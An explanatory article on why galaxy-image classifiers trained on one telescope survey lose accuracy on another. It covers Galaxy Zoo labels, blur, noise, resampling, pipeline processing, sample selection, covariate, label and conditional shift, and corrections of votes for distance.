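# Distribution shift between telescope surveys: why image classifiers trained on one sky survey fail on another, and what helps

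## Sky surveys and the classifiers trained on them

In a sky survey, a telescope images a large part of the sky in a uniform way, so that astronomers can study millions of objects together instead of choosing targets one by one. Nobody can look at all the images, so astronomers train image classifiers, usually neural networks, to sort galaxies by shape or pick out rare objects. A classifier that does well on the survey it was trained on often makes more errors on images from another telescope, even when the galaxies are of the same kinds. Machine-learning researchers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that the data a model is used on differ statistically from its training data.

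*From Galaxy Zoo DECaLS to BASS/MzLS* (Ye et al., 2024) reports a typical case of a classifier losing accuracy on a new survey. Ye and colleagues trained a network on images from one survey, DECaLS, using shape labels that volunteers had given to 253,287 galaxies. They then applied it to galaxies of similar brightness, size and distance from a neighbouring pair of surveys, BASS and MzLS. On the simplest question, whether a galaxy looks smooth or has features such as a disc, the network's accuracy fell from 94.8% on DECaLS to 83.4% on BASS/MzLS. The two test samples contained different galaxies, so differences between the telescopes may not explain the whole gap.

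The researchers train the classifier on labelled images from DECaLS, the source survey, and then apply it to BASS/MzLS, the target survey. They had 248,088 BASS/MzLS galaxies to classify and used no labels for them in training. A new survey usually has plenty of these unlabelled target images but lacks labels. In this case, volunteers' votes existed for only 3,618 galaxies, in a strip of sky that both surveys had covered.

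### The surveys

Survey areas come in square degrees; one square degree is about five full Moons.

- **SDSS**, the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, imaged about a third of the sky from a 2.5-metre telescope in New Mexico, mostly in the 2000s. Many of the older labelled galaxy samples come from it.
- **DECaLS**, the Dark Energy Camera Legacy Survey, covers about 9,000 square degrees from a 4-metre telescope in Chile and reaches fainter objects than SDSS.
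- **BASS/MzLS**, the Beijing-Arizona Sky Survey and the Mayall z-band Legacy Survey, share some 5,000 square degrees of northern sky. Two telescopes in Arizona took the images in different colours, and researchers combine them.
- **DES**, the Dark Energy Survey, used the same camera as DECaLS on about 5,000 square degrees of southern sky.
- **KiDS**, the Kilo-Degree Survey, covers a smaller area from a 2.6-metre telescope in Chile.
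- **HSC**, named after the Hyper Suprime-Cam camera on the 8.2-metre Subaru telescope in Hawaii, trades area for much fainter objects.
- **Euclid** is a European space telescope with a 1.2-metre mirror, launched in July 2023, that is to cover 14,000 square degrees from above the atmosphere.
- **Rubin/LSST** is the Legacy Survey of Space and Time at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile. It will cover the southern sky every few nights for ten years, and it began at the end of June 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026).

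### Where the labels come from

Most galaxy-shape labels come from Galaxy Zoo, an online project that has shown galaxy images to volunteers since 2007. It began with coarse classes for SDSS galaxies and later moved to a tree of questions. Volunteers first decide whether a galaxy is smooth or featured. Those who choose "featured" then say whether it is a disc seen edge-on, and only those who answer no get questions about bars and spiral arms. The DECaLS version has ten usable questions with 34 possible answers in total.

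The project combines the answers into vote fractions. If 40 people see a galaxy and 28 of them choose "featured", the vote fraction for that answer is 0.70. A fraction keeps some of the doubt that a single class would hide, but researchers usually need a definite answer to score a classifier. Ye and colleagues accepted an answer as true when at least 30 people had voted on the question and more than half of them chose it, and they applied the same condition to the questions leading up to it. This rule leaves far fewer labels for later questions. In their DECaLS test sample, 8,609 galaxies qualified for the first question and 1,558 for the number of spiral arms. In BASS/MzLS, the counts were 835 and 79.

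These labels depend on human judgement in a way that measurements of a galaxy's brightness do not. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) lists tiredness, personal bias and differing interpretations of the scheme as sources of inconsistency among expert classifiers, and notes that a model may be marked wrong for a reasonable classification of an ambiguous galaxy. Galaxy Zoo's organisers also revise the question tree to suit what each survey's images can show. *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) notes that the DECaLS version changed the questions on bulges, spiral arms and interactions.

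Labels also arrive later than images, and for far fewer galaxies. *Euclid: Quick Data Release (Q1) – Exploring the detailed visual morphology of galaxies in clusters* (2026) reports that 9,976 volunteers made 2.9 million classifications of 114,000 galaxies for Euclid's small early release of 2025. That is about 25 per galaxy. The labelled galaxies may not be typical of the rest. *Machine learning technique for morphological classification of galaxies from SDSS* (2026) describes systematic differences in brightness and apparent size between the SDSS galaxies with Galaxy Zoo labels and the rest, which a trained network then classified.

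### Training and the representation

A neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on labelled images, uses a formula called the loss to measure how far its output is from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. These steps repeat until the loss on a set of held-back images stops falling. The held-back images normally come from the same survey as the training images, so a good score on them is no evidence of how well the network will perform on any other survey.

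The classifier's calculation has two stages. The first turns the image into a list of numbers, called its representation. In *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 384 numbers per galaxy, computed by a network already trained on about 142 million everyday images. The second stage, which is much simpler, scores each possible answer by multiplying the representation entry by entry with that answer's own list of weights and adding up the results. The classifier chooses the answer with the highest score. If a different telescope changes the image enough to change the representation, the scores change too, even though the galaxy and the weights are the same.

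To predict vote fractions instead of a single class, Ye and colleagues followed a method from earlier Galaxy Zoo work. For each question the network outputs one positive number α per answer, and together these describe a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of fractions that add up to one. Let N be the number of people who voted on the question, k the votes for each answer and ρ the unknown chances that a volunteer picks each answer. The loss for the question is then

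−log ∫ Multinomial(k | ρ, N) · Dirichlet(ρ | α) dρ,

which is large when the network's output makes the actual votes improbable. The predicted vote fraction for an answer is its α divided by the sum of all the α's. Outputs of 70 and 30 give a fraction of 0.70, and so do 7 and 3, but the spread around it is about 0.05 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. The network can therefore express doubt, though it has learned how much doubt is appropriate from source images only.

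### Counting the errors

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 galaxies have a bar, a straight band of stars across the centre, and that a classifier sorts all 1,000 as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Classified as barred | Classified as unbarred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: barred | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Label: unbarred | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, (80 + 860) / 1,000 or 94%. Recall, which astronomers often call completeness, is the share of the barred galaxies that the classifier finds, 80 / 100 or 80%. Precision, often called purity, is the share of its "barred" answers that are right, 80 / 120 or 67%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. It is low whenever precision or recall is low.

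A classifier can fail badly on a new survey even though its accuracy drops only slightly. If the same classifier found only 40 of the bars on a blurrier survey, with nothing else changed, its accuracy would fall from 94% to 90%, the same as that of a program that labels every galaxy "unbarred".

For questions with several answers, researchers compute these figures for each class and then average them. Weighting the classes by size makes average recall identical to accuracy, which is why the recall and accuracy columns match in the results of Ye and colleagues. Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight. Xie and colleagues trained small classifiers on their 384 numbers with 1% of the available labels and got macro-F1 scores between 0.80 and 0.86 on three two-answer questions. They got only 0.48 on spiral structure, where one answer outnumbered the other by 31 to 1 and always giving the more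 common answer would have scored 0.49.

### Euclid's release of November 2026

The Euclid mission published its first major set of data on 12 November 2026. The data cover more than a billion objects over an area of sky as big as 9,500 full Moons, according to ESA's *Euclid lays the foundation for its best-ever 3D map of the Universe*. The Euclid Collaboration's overview, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026), reports that over 900 million of those objects are galaxies. If volunteers classified each galaxy 25 times, they would have to make more than 22 billion classifications.

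The release also produced the largest catalogue so far of strong gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of a more distant object into arcs or several images. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) presents 15,072 high-confidence candidates, 6,073 graded as sure and 8,999 as probable. Five networks scored 68 million images. Volunteers inspected the 220,000 most promising, along with 50,000 drawn at random to show how common detectable lenses are, and researchers graded the roughly 30,000 that passed this screening.

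Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, explain that every object in this search starts with a 0.05% probability of being a lens, and that each volunteer's vote changes this probability by an amount that depends on how well the volunteer has done on test images. A "lens" vote from someone who is right nine times in ten, on lenses and non-lenses alike, multiplies the odds by nine, so four such votes take an object from 0.05% to about 77%. Holloway and colleagues estimate that the whole search found 73% of the sure lenses, but only 34% of the sure and probable ones together.

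Because lenses are so rare, such a search is very sensitive to small changes in a network. Forecasts put about 23,000 discoverable lenses in this area. A network that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would return about 21,000 lenses and 680,000 false alarms, a precision of 3%. If a change of telescope raised the false alarm rate to 2%, the extra false alarms alone would be over twenty times as many as the researchers graded. The Euclid team had real lenses from the early release, first searched 200 square degrees of the new data to find more, and then retrained the networks on them, so it did not rely on transfer from other surveys.

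### Errors that nobody sees

A classifier of this kind produces an answer for any image of the right dimensions, regardless of which telescope took it, and astronomers can't measure its accuracy on the target survey without labels from that survey. The errors can also be biased in one direction. When Ye and colleagues applied their DECaLS network directly to BASS/MzLS, it greatly underestimated the share of galaxies with bars. An astronomer who used that output to compare the two regions would find fewer bars in the northern sky because the cameras differ.

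Other researchers build on these outputs. The detailed shape catalogue from Euclid's early release covers 380,111 galaxies, and its vote fractions are predictions by Zoobot, a network trained on Galaxy Zoo votes. *Galaxy Spiral Arm Count vs. Concentration and Mass* (2026) uses them to study spiral arms. *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1): The geometry of dark matter halos from extragalactic streams* (2026) starts from 4,000 galaxies that the same catalogue marks as strongly disturbed. Xie and colleagues trained their own classifiers on the catalogue's confident predictions, so mistakes in those predictions could pass into the new models. Zoobot's training included volunteers' labels for Euclid images. A classifier carried over from another survey without such labels would pass its errors into later work in the same way, with less to limit them.

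Sky surveys are convenient for studying distribution shift in general. In many fields it is hard to tell what has changed between two sets of images, but between surveys the main causes are physical, such as noise, blur and depth, and astronomers already measure them routinely. Galaxies also keep their shape over any human timescale, so when two telescopes have imaged the same galaxy, only the observation differs. *SpecLess* (Aydin and Tanrıver, 2026) used 12,301 galaxies common to SDSS and KiDS, with the same labels in both surveys. Its classifiers worked from catalogued brightnesses and colours, not images, and still lost performance between surveys, by an amount that depended on which survey had supplied the training data.

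## How two surveys record the same galaxy differently

A galaxy's light passes through the atmosphere, a telescope, a filter and a camera, and then through a long chain of software, before it becomes a cutout, the small image that a classifier receives. One formula covers the whole path:

d = P[ S( h ∗ ∫ T(λ) f(λ) dλ ) + n ]

f(λ) is the true scene at wavelength λ. T is the fraction of light at each wavelength that makes it through the air, the filter and the detector, and the integral adds up that light. The star symbol stands for convolution with the PSF h, which blurs the scene by replacing every point of light with a copy of the PSF. S samples the result in pixels, n is noise, and P is the pipeline that produces the finished cutout d. Two surveys that image the same galaxy share f, but every other part of the formula can differ.

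### The surveys in numbers

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes, a scale on which larger numbers mean fainter objects and a difference of 2.5 magnitudes is a factor of ten in brightness. The letters u, g, r, i, z and y stand for filters that run from the near ultraviolet to the near infrared. The table compares seven surveys in the r filter, which passes orange and red light.

| Survey | Filters | PSF width (arcsec) | Pixel scale (arcsec) | Depth (magnitudes) | Meaning of the depth |
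|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDSS | u g r i z | 1.12 | 0.396 | 22.2 | quoted limit |
| DECaLS | g r z | 1.18 | 0.262 | 24.2 | point source, 5σ |
| BASS/MzLS | g r (BASS), z (MzLS) | 1.47 | 0.454 (BASS) | 23.8 | point source, 5σ |
| DES | g r i z Y | 0.95 | 0.263 | 24.4 | 1.95-arcsec aperture, 10σ |
| KiDS | u g r i | 0.70 | 0.214 | 24.8 | 2-arcsec aperture, 5σ |
| HSC, widest part | g r i z y | 0.75 | 0.168 | 26.5 | point source, 5σ |
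| Rubin, first preview | u g r i z y | 1.14 (all filters) | 0.2 | 26.0 | point source, 5σ, deepest field |

The PSF widths of the first three surveys come from *Overview of the DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys* (2018), and the depths of DECaLS and BASS/MzLS from *Galaxy Zoo DESI* (2023). *DeepAstroUDA* (Ćiprijanović, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) gives the pixel scale and depth of SDSS. The other rows come from the surveys' own release papers: *The Dark Energy Survey Data Release 2* (Abbott, Adamów and colleagues, 2021), *The fifth data release of the Kilo Degree Survey* (Wright, Kuijken and colleagues, 2025), *Third Data Release of the Hyper Suprime-Cam Subaru Strategic Program* (Aihara, AlSayyad and colleagues, 2021) and *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026). Rubin's pixel scale comes from *Combining Rubin and Roman photometry and its implications for photometric redshift estimation*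 (Shin, 2026).

The depths in the table are not directly comparable. A 5σ limit is the brightness at which an object's signal is five times the noise. DES uses ten times the noise, and its 5σ limit would be about 25.2. Ćiprijanović and colleagues put the DECaLS limit at 23.6, close to the depth of a single exposure (23.5), while the table's 24.2 is for several exposures combined.

The typical blur in DES and DECaLS images differs by about a fifth, even though both surveys used the same telescope and camera. The DES figure covers only exposures that passed quality checks, and the weather and observing schedule also affect blur.

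### Filters, blur and pixels

Filters with the same letter differ slightly between surveys. The BASS camera is unusually sensitive to blue light, and the conversion formulas in the *Overview of the DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys* imply that a star of average colour appears about 4% fainter in the BASS g filter than in the DECaLS one. The difference in r is below 1%. A missing filter matters more, because spiral arms contain many young blue stars and stand out in g, while bars consist mostly of older, redder stars. DECaLS has no i images for a network trained on g, r and i images from SDSS, and z is only an approximate substitute.

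Blur makes spiral arms and bars harder to see. If a galaxy's spiral arms are a distance L apart and brightness varies smoothly between them, a bell-shaped PSF of width w leaves a fraction exp(−3.56 w²/L²) of the contrast. For arms 3 arcseconds apart, that is 82% in KiDS, 58% in DECaLS and 43% in BASS. Blur also makes a narrow bar fade into the surrounding light. Even after Ye and colleagues adapted their network to BASS/MzLS, its output on bars was inconclusive for more galaxies there than in DECaLS, which is consistent with the lower resolution.

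The blur also varies between filters. In BASS/MzLS the typical width is 1.61 arcseconds in g but only 1.01 in z, because the z images come from a different telescope. If a colour picture shows z as red and g as blue, a compact white nucleus appears to have a reddish centre and a bluish rim. In DECaLS the widths range only from 1.29 to 1.11 arcseconds, so these false colours are weaker.

Pixel size limits the detail in an image less than blur does, because the PSF is at least 2.8 pixels wide in every survey in the table. But pixel size also determines how many pixels a galaxy spans, and a network works on pixels. A galaxy 20 arcseconds across spans about 50 pixels in SDSS, 76 in DECaLS and 119 in HSC. Without rescaling, the same spiral arm is more than twice as many pixels wide in HSC as in SDSS.

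### Noise and exposure time

Most of the noise in a survey image comes from the night sky, which glows faintly even in dark places. Light arrives as separate photons, and if a pixel collects N of them on average, its count varies by about √N between exposures. Ten times the exposure time therefore gives ten times the signal but only √10, or about 3.2, times the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of 3.2, so the survey can detect objects 3.2 times fainter, which is 2.5 log₁₀(3.2) or about 1.25 magnitudes.

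According to *Multiplicity of Cool Stars and their Evolution* (2026), Rubin should reach a magnitude of about 24.7 in the r band with one visit to a field and 27.5 with all its visits combined. By the same rule, that gain of 2.8 magnitudes takes about 170 visits. A classifier trained on Rubin's early images will therefore have to classify much less noisy images of the same galaxies later in the survey. Ćiprijanović and colleagues built a test of this kind from simulated galaxies, using r-band exposures of 552 seconds for one year of observing and ten times as long for ten years.

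High noise obscures faint, extended features most. In the r filter, the sky over DES typically has a brightness of 21.2 magnitudes per square arcsecond. The outer disc of a spiral galaxy, at 25 magnitudes per square arcsecond, adds about 3% to that. A tidal tail, a stream of stars pulled out by a passing galaxy, adds only about 0.5% if its brightness is 27. In a shallow image the disc or tail can vanish, leaving a smooth, round centre. Ćiprijanović and colleagues point out that DECaLS images show spiral arms, weak bars and tidal features that were invisible in SDSS.

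For diffuse light, astronomers use a different limit, the faintest surface brightness they can detect over a patch of sky 10 arcseconds on a side. Thuruthipilly, Lisiecki and colleagues (2026), in *From DES to KiDS*, give 3σ limits in r of 27.9 magnitudes per square arcsecond for the first DES release, which used three of the survey's six years, and 28.7 for KiDS. By the same definition, *Rubin LSST DP2 unveils almost-dark galaxies in the Virgo Cluster* (2026) reports a limit of 30.4 for one deep Rubin field, which is ten times fainter than the DES limit.

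### How resampling turns noise into texture

BASS pixels are 0.454 arcseconds wide, and the Legacy Surveys' software converts them to 0.262 arcseconds to match DECaLS. The new image therefore has three pixels for every one that the camera measured. The software computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the original pixels around it, so neighbouring new pixels share some originals. If one original pixel is too bright by chance, a small clump of new pixels is too bright as well.

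With linear interpolation, the simplest method, the noise in adjacent new pixels has an average correlation of about 0.64, and the scatter from pixel to pixel falls to about two thirds of its original size. DECaLS images also need interpolation, because no two exposures line up exactly, but their pixel size doesn't change, so the correlation is only 0.25. Other interpolation methods give different values.

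Resampling an image correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels, so noise measured pixel by pixel underestimates the noise over larger areas, as the paper on a widely used resampling method, *Drizzle*, explains. If each pixel has a noise of 1, independent of its neighbours, the average of a block of N by N pixels has a noise of 1/N. *The Hubble Deep Field* reports about 1.9/N for its resampled images. For KiDS, Wright and colleagues calculate an r depth of 25.1 if they ignore the correlations and 24.8 if they allow for them. The true depth lies between the two, because light from faint sources contaminates the lower figure.

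Correlated noise from resampling is visible to the eye. In *Probing sub-galactic mass structure with the power spectrum of surface-brightness anomalies* (2023), a resampled image of blank sky looks patchy, while artificial noise with the same total variance does not. The correlation also depends on the software used to combine images. In *Ultra-deep Ks-band Imaging of the Hubble Frontier Fields* (2016), images combined with SWarp, the program that DES uses, had correlated noise between pixels one or two apart. Drizzle nearly removed the correlation when set to shrink each input pixel before adding it to the output.

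The first layers of an image classifier combine small patches of neighbouring pixels, often three by three, so they respond to the grain of the background noise even in empty sky. The coarser grain of BASS is absent from DECaLS images and can change how a network trained only on DECaLS represents a galaxy. Ye and colleagues note that resampling altered the background noise in BASS/MzLS. Their accuracy figures do not separate this effect from the effects of blur and depth, so it is unknown how much of the loss in accuracy it explains.

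### The pipeline as a cause of its own

Even the same exposures can yield different images. HSC's third release contains two versions of each combined image that differ only in how the software removed the sky. A pipeline estimates the sky's glow from the pixels around an object, then subtracts it. If the patches it uses are not much larger than a galaxy, it subtracts some of the galaxy's outer light along with the sky.

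HSC's first release removed too much light around bright galaxies, according to *The Hyper Suprime-Cam extended Point Spread Functions and applications* (2023). For the second, the team estimated the sky over larger areas, which preserved the faint outskirts but produced false detections and made many faint objects appear far too large. The third release keeps this kind of image for studying large galaxies and adds another for finding and measuring objects, in which the software subtracts the sky again on a 21.5-arcsecond grid. Aihara and colleagues report that this second subtraction removes the wings of bright objects but does not affect objects smaller than about 30 arcseconds. A large spiral with a faint outer disc can therefore look different in the two versions.

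The Legacy Surveys estimate the sky in boxes 1,024 pixels wide, or 268 arcseconds for DECaLS and 465 for BASS. Abbott and colleagues warn that local sky subtraction in DES can create artefacts near large galaxies, and they also provide images without that subtraction.

Surveys can also use different units for pixel values. The zero-point of an image is the magnitude of an object whose pixel values add up to 1. DES sets it to 30 for all its combined images. In an image with a zero-point of 22.5, the same galaxy has pixel values 1,000 times smaller. A network trained on one scale and given the other without conversion would receive values far outside the range of its training data. Calibration errors are much smaller, about 1% in DES.

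The software that separates overlapping objects can also split a single galaxy into several sources. In HSC, a peak of brightness in one filter counts as a new source if it lies at least 1 arcsecond from every peak already found in the other filters, so bright knots in a large spiral can become separate sources. The *Overview of the DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys* also lists false sources in the diffuse light of large galaxies. A cutout centred on such a fragment shows the galaxy off to one side, and the catalogue understates the galaxy's brightness and size.

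Astronomers then adjust the contrast. The centre of a galaxy can be hundreds of times brighter than its arms, so they often compress the brightness range with an arcsinh function, which is nearly linear for faint pixels and logarithmic for bright ones. Shin displays simulated Rubin images by setting the 1st percentile of the pixel values to black and the 99.5th to white, and the function changes from linear to logarithmic at 10% of that range. A spiral arm at 5% of the range then appears at about 16% of full brightness. Because the limits depend on everything in the cutout, a bright star next to the galaxy can darken its arms. Noise also shifts the black level, so the same settings give different results in a shallow survey and a deep one.

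Making colour pictures involves similar choices. Galaxy Zoo slightly reduced the colour saturation of images from a deep strip of SDSS, which combine about 50 exposures, to make the background noise less obvious. These pictures would therefore have paler colours as well as less noise than the ordinary SDSS pictures used to train a network. Ye and colleagues avoided differences in display by training on calibrated pixel values.

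A cutout of 256 by 256 pixels also covers a different amount of sky in each survey, spanning 67 arcseconds in DECaLS, 101 in SDSS and 43 in HSC. In the DECaLS and BASS/MzLS samples, a few very near galaxies extend beyond the edge. If researchers crop each image according to the galaxy's measured size, as Ćiprijanović and colleagues did, the framing depends on how much of the galaxy the software detected, which in turn depends on the survey's depth. Matching units, blur and pixel scale before classification removes some of these differences.

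### Which galaxies enter the sample

Researchers choose galaxies for classification from a catalogue, usually with a limit on brightness. Ćiprijanović and colleagues set the limit at magnitude 17.0 in r for SDSS and 17.77 for DECaLS, so the DECaLS sample could include galaxies half as bright as the faintest in the SDSS sample. If galaxies fill space evenly, the fainter limit admits almost three times as many per square degree. Ye and colleagues used 17.77 for both of their surveys.

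Diffuse galaxies are harder to select consistently because they are selected by surface brightness and size, and measurements of both depend on the image. Thuruthipilly and colleagues used cuts on size, shape, surface brightness and colour to reduce 138 million KiDS sources to 322,278 candidates. Galaxies that failed these cuts never reached the network. They wanted galaxies with a radius above 2.5 arcseconds but set the cut at 2, because the software typically underestimates such radii by about 20%.

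The surface-brightness cuts for the two surveys also differed. The DES training galaxies had to be fainter than 24.2 magnitudes per square arcsecond in g, and the KiDS candidates fainter than 23.0 in r. Thuruthipilly and colleagues chose the second value to make the samples broadly similar, since these galaxies are usually 0 to 1 magnitude brighter in r than in g. But a galaxy with 23.8 in g and 23.5 in r passes the KiDS cut and fails the DES one. The network therefore had to classify some KiDS galaxies of a kind excluded from the DES sample.

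A fainter brightness limit also changes how the selected galaxies look. A galaxy just bright enough to meet a limit of magnitude 17.0 could be 1.43 times farther away and still meet a limit of 17.77, but it would appear only 70% as large. Spiral arms 3 arcseconds apart would then appear 2.1 arcseconds apart, and the DECaLS blur would leave about a third of their contrast instead of 58%.

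## Three kinds of shift, and what counts as a correct label

Blur, noise and selection affect the data in different ways, and a remedy for one can fail on another. Let x be an image and y its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each image and label occur together in a survey, and it splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes which images the survey contains, and p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the image, which a classifier tries to estimate. In the other split, p(y) is the share of each class and p(x | y) describes the images that each class produces. With S for the source survey and T for the target survey, the definitions are:

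- Covariate shift: p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), but p_S(y | x) = p_T(y | x).
- Label shift: p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), but p_S(x | y) = p_T(x | y).
- Conditional shift: p(y | x) and p(x | y) both differ between the surveys.

Label shift also changes p(y | x) for any image that could belong to more than one class. By Bayes' rule, p_T(y | x) is proportional to p_S(y | x) · p_T(y) / p_S(y). Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of lenses and non-lenses gives an image a 99% probability of being a lens. In the Euclid search, where each object had a prior probability of 0.05% of being a lens, the odds for that image would be 99 × 0.0005 / 0.9995, or about 1 to 20, which is a probability of under 5%.

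Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in both surveys for any given image. But the noise pattern in an image often reveals which telescope took it. When it does, no image could come from both surveys, so there are no shared images on which to compare p(y | x), and covariate shift becomes an assumption that one labelling rule suits both sets of images.

### What each remedy assumes

Under covariate shift, researchers can weight each source image by w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x) during training. The weighted average loss on the source survey then equals the average loss on the target survey, because p(y | x) is the same in both. The weights are defined only if the source survey includes every kind of image found in the target survey. Under label shift, the Bayes formula above corrects the classifier's output without retraining if each class looks the same in both surveys and the source labels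 include every class.

*Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026) explains that alignment requires the surveys to share both p(y | x) and the class proportions, p(y). Alignment compares only the overall distributions of the representations, which depend on the class proportions. If the proportions differ, a network can match the distributions only by distorting its predictions. Harmonisation assumes that images processed to look alike should have the same label. Pseudo-labels help only if most of the labels the model assigns to target images are right.

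None of these remedies can detect a conditional shift from unlabelled target images alone. Those images provide information only about p_T(x), which is compatible with many versions of p_T(y | x). To detect the shift, researchers need labels from the target survey or outside knowledge, such as a measurement of how many bars a given blur hides.

### A bar that blur erases

*The detectability of bars at high redshift* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a bar remains detectable if it is longer than twice the width of the PSF. At typical r-band PSF widths, that threshold is 2.4 arcseconds in DECaLS and 2.9 in BASS/MzLS, so a bar 2.6 arcseconds long would be visible in DECaLS but not in BASS/MzLS. Whether "no bar" is a wrong label for the BASS/MzLS image depends on whether the label is meant to describe the galaxy itself or only what the image shows.

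A label can describe the galaxy itself (the galaxy reading) or what a viewer would say about a particular image of it (the image reading). If a galaxy has a bar that isn't visible in the image, the label "no bar" is wrong on the galaxy reading but correct on the image reading.

The reading also determines the kind of shift. In an invented example, 100 of 300 face-on discs have bars, and a sharp survey misses 10 of the bars while a blurry one misses 50. In the sharp survey, 10 of the 210 discs that look unbarred actually have a bar (5%), compared with 50 of 250 (20%) in the blurry one. On the galaxy reading, p(y | x) has changed, so this is conditional shift, and a classifier trained on the sharp survey would greatly underestimate the probability that such discs in the blurry survey have a bar. On the image reading, this is covariate shift, because viewers label these discs "no bar" in both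 surveys and only the mix of images has changed.

Galaxy Zoo mostly follows the image reading. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) explains that the project asks whether a galaxy looks "smooth" or "featured", not whether it is elliptical or a disc, so that people without training can answer. It notes exceptions, such as the question about merging galaxies, which requires some interpretation. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), which covers a later round with deep HSC images, states that votes inevitably reflect a galaxy's appearance and not its true form. But astronomers who count bars to learn how galaxies evolve want the galaxy reading.

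Experiments can mix the two readings implicitly. Ye and colleagues tested their network on BASS/MzLS images, but the votes they used as correct answers came from DECaLS images of the same galaxies. If a bar was visible only in DECaLS, predicting "no bar" from the blurrier BASS/MzLS image counted as an error. Some of the drop in accuracy they measured may therefore reflect missing information, which no training method can restore.

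Ye and colleagues also compared their adapted network with newer votes that covered the BASS/MzLS region. Its accuracy on how tightly spiral arms wind was 66% when measured against these votes and 80% against the DECaLS votes. For the number of arms, the accuracies were 75% and 86%. They call this preliminary evidence that resolution affects votes on fine structure. Each percentage comes from fewer than 100 galaxies, and the two tests used different galaxies, so the gaps are only about twice the statistical uncertainty.

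### Arms that only the deeper image shows

The best evidence on how votes change between surveys comes from galaxies that volunteers classified twice. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* compares votes on SDSS and DECaLS images of the same 33,124 galaxies. For galaxies with an ambiguous "featured" fraction, between about 0.25 and 0.75, that fraction rose by a median of 0.13 in the deeper DECaLS images. Among galaxies that most volunteers called featured in both surveys, the median vote for spiral arms rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and the median vote for a bar from 0.21 to 0.24. The team inspected galaxies with the largest increases, and most showed real detail that was invisible in the SDSS images. Depth is probably the main cause, but the images also differed in filters and processing.

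A comparison within SDSS suggests the same. *Galaxy Zoo 2* (2013) reports more "features or disk" votes at all distances when volunteers saw the combined exposures of the deep strip instead of single ones. Volunteers also classified two differently processed versions of the combined images. The average votes differed by less than 0.05 for 33 of the 37 answers, but the vote for a "just noticeable" central bulge was 35% higher in one version than the other. So processing alone may shift some labels, although the team did not investigate the cause.

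*The Galaxy Zoo Catalogs for Galaxy And Mass Assembly (GAMA) Survey* (Holwerda, Robertson and colleagues, 2024) compares KiDS votes with Zoobot's predicted votes for the same galaxies in the shallower Legacy Surveys, so the differences include Zoobot's own errors. "Smooth" was more common in the shallower survey. The two sets agreed well on average but differed widely for individual galaxies. The correlation was 0.97 for whether a disc is edge-on, 0.80 for whether it has spiral arms, and 0.56 for whether it has exactly one arm.

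Holwerda and colleagues also found that 19% of the disc-like galaxies that experts had classed as smooth from SDSS images showed weak spiral features in the KiDS votes. Both sets of labels can be right if a label describes the image, since each set was based on different images. If a label describes the galaxy itself, the experts' labels were wrong from the start, and a network trained on them learned the mistakes.

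This matters when researchers copy a galaxy's label from one survey's image to another's. A "smooth" label copied from the shallow survey to a deep image with visible arms is wrong on both readings. A "spiral" label copied from the deep survey to a shallow image with no visible arms is right only on the galaxy reading, and the network must learn to infer the arms from other clues, such as colour.

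Labels also depend on the wording of the question. For DECaLS, Galaxy Zoo replaced the answers "yes" and "no" to the bar question with "strong", "weak" and "no". Of 220 galaxies that an earlier expert catalogue listed as barred, a majority of volunteers reported a bar in 120 under the old wording and in 184 under the new. This change is conditional shift on either reading, and a classifier trained on the old answers and tested on the new ones would seem to miss many bars even if the telescope had not changed.

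### Correcting votes for distance

A distant galaxy looks smaller and fainter than an identical one nearby, so it gets fewer votes for fine features. Galaxy Zoo tries to correct for this by estimating the votes the galaxy would have received if it were nearby. This moves the label from describing the image towards describing the galaxy itself. Astronomers measure distance by redshift (z), the amount by which the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light.

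*Galaxy Zoo 2* groups galaxies by true brightness and physical size, and assumes that each group has the same average mix of shapes at every distance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ratio of "featured" to "smooth" votes in one group is 1 to 1 for nearby galaxies but 1 to 3 for distant ones. The correction then multiplies the ratio for each distant galaxy by three, so vote fractions of 0.40 featured and 0.60 smooth become 0.67 and 0.33.

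Hart and colleagues (2016), in *Galaxy Zoo*, found that this method corrects the average but leaves too many galaxies with intermediate votes, so they matched galaxies by rank instead. In their example, a distant galaxy with a "featured" vote of 0.18 ranks above 80% of similar galaxies at its distance. The nearby galaxy with the same rank has a vote of 0.65, so they raise the distant galaxy's vote to 0.65. Rank matching cannot correct a vote of zero, because nobody has reported any sign of the feature.

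A third approach uses simulated images, so that the true answer is known. *Galaxy Zoo* (2016), which covers images from the Hubble Space Telescope, took SDSS images of 288 nearby galaxies and simulated how Hubble would record them at greater distances. One galaxy's "featured" vote fell from 0.90 to 0.225 as the simulated distance grew. The team could recover the original vote from the reduced one in 49% of the simulated images. In another 49% they could give only a lower limit because, as with the erased bar, two different kinds of galaxy had become hard to tell apart: faded discs and true ellipticals received the same low votes.

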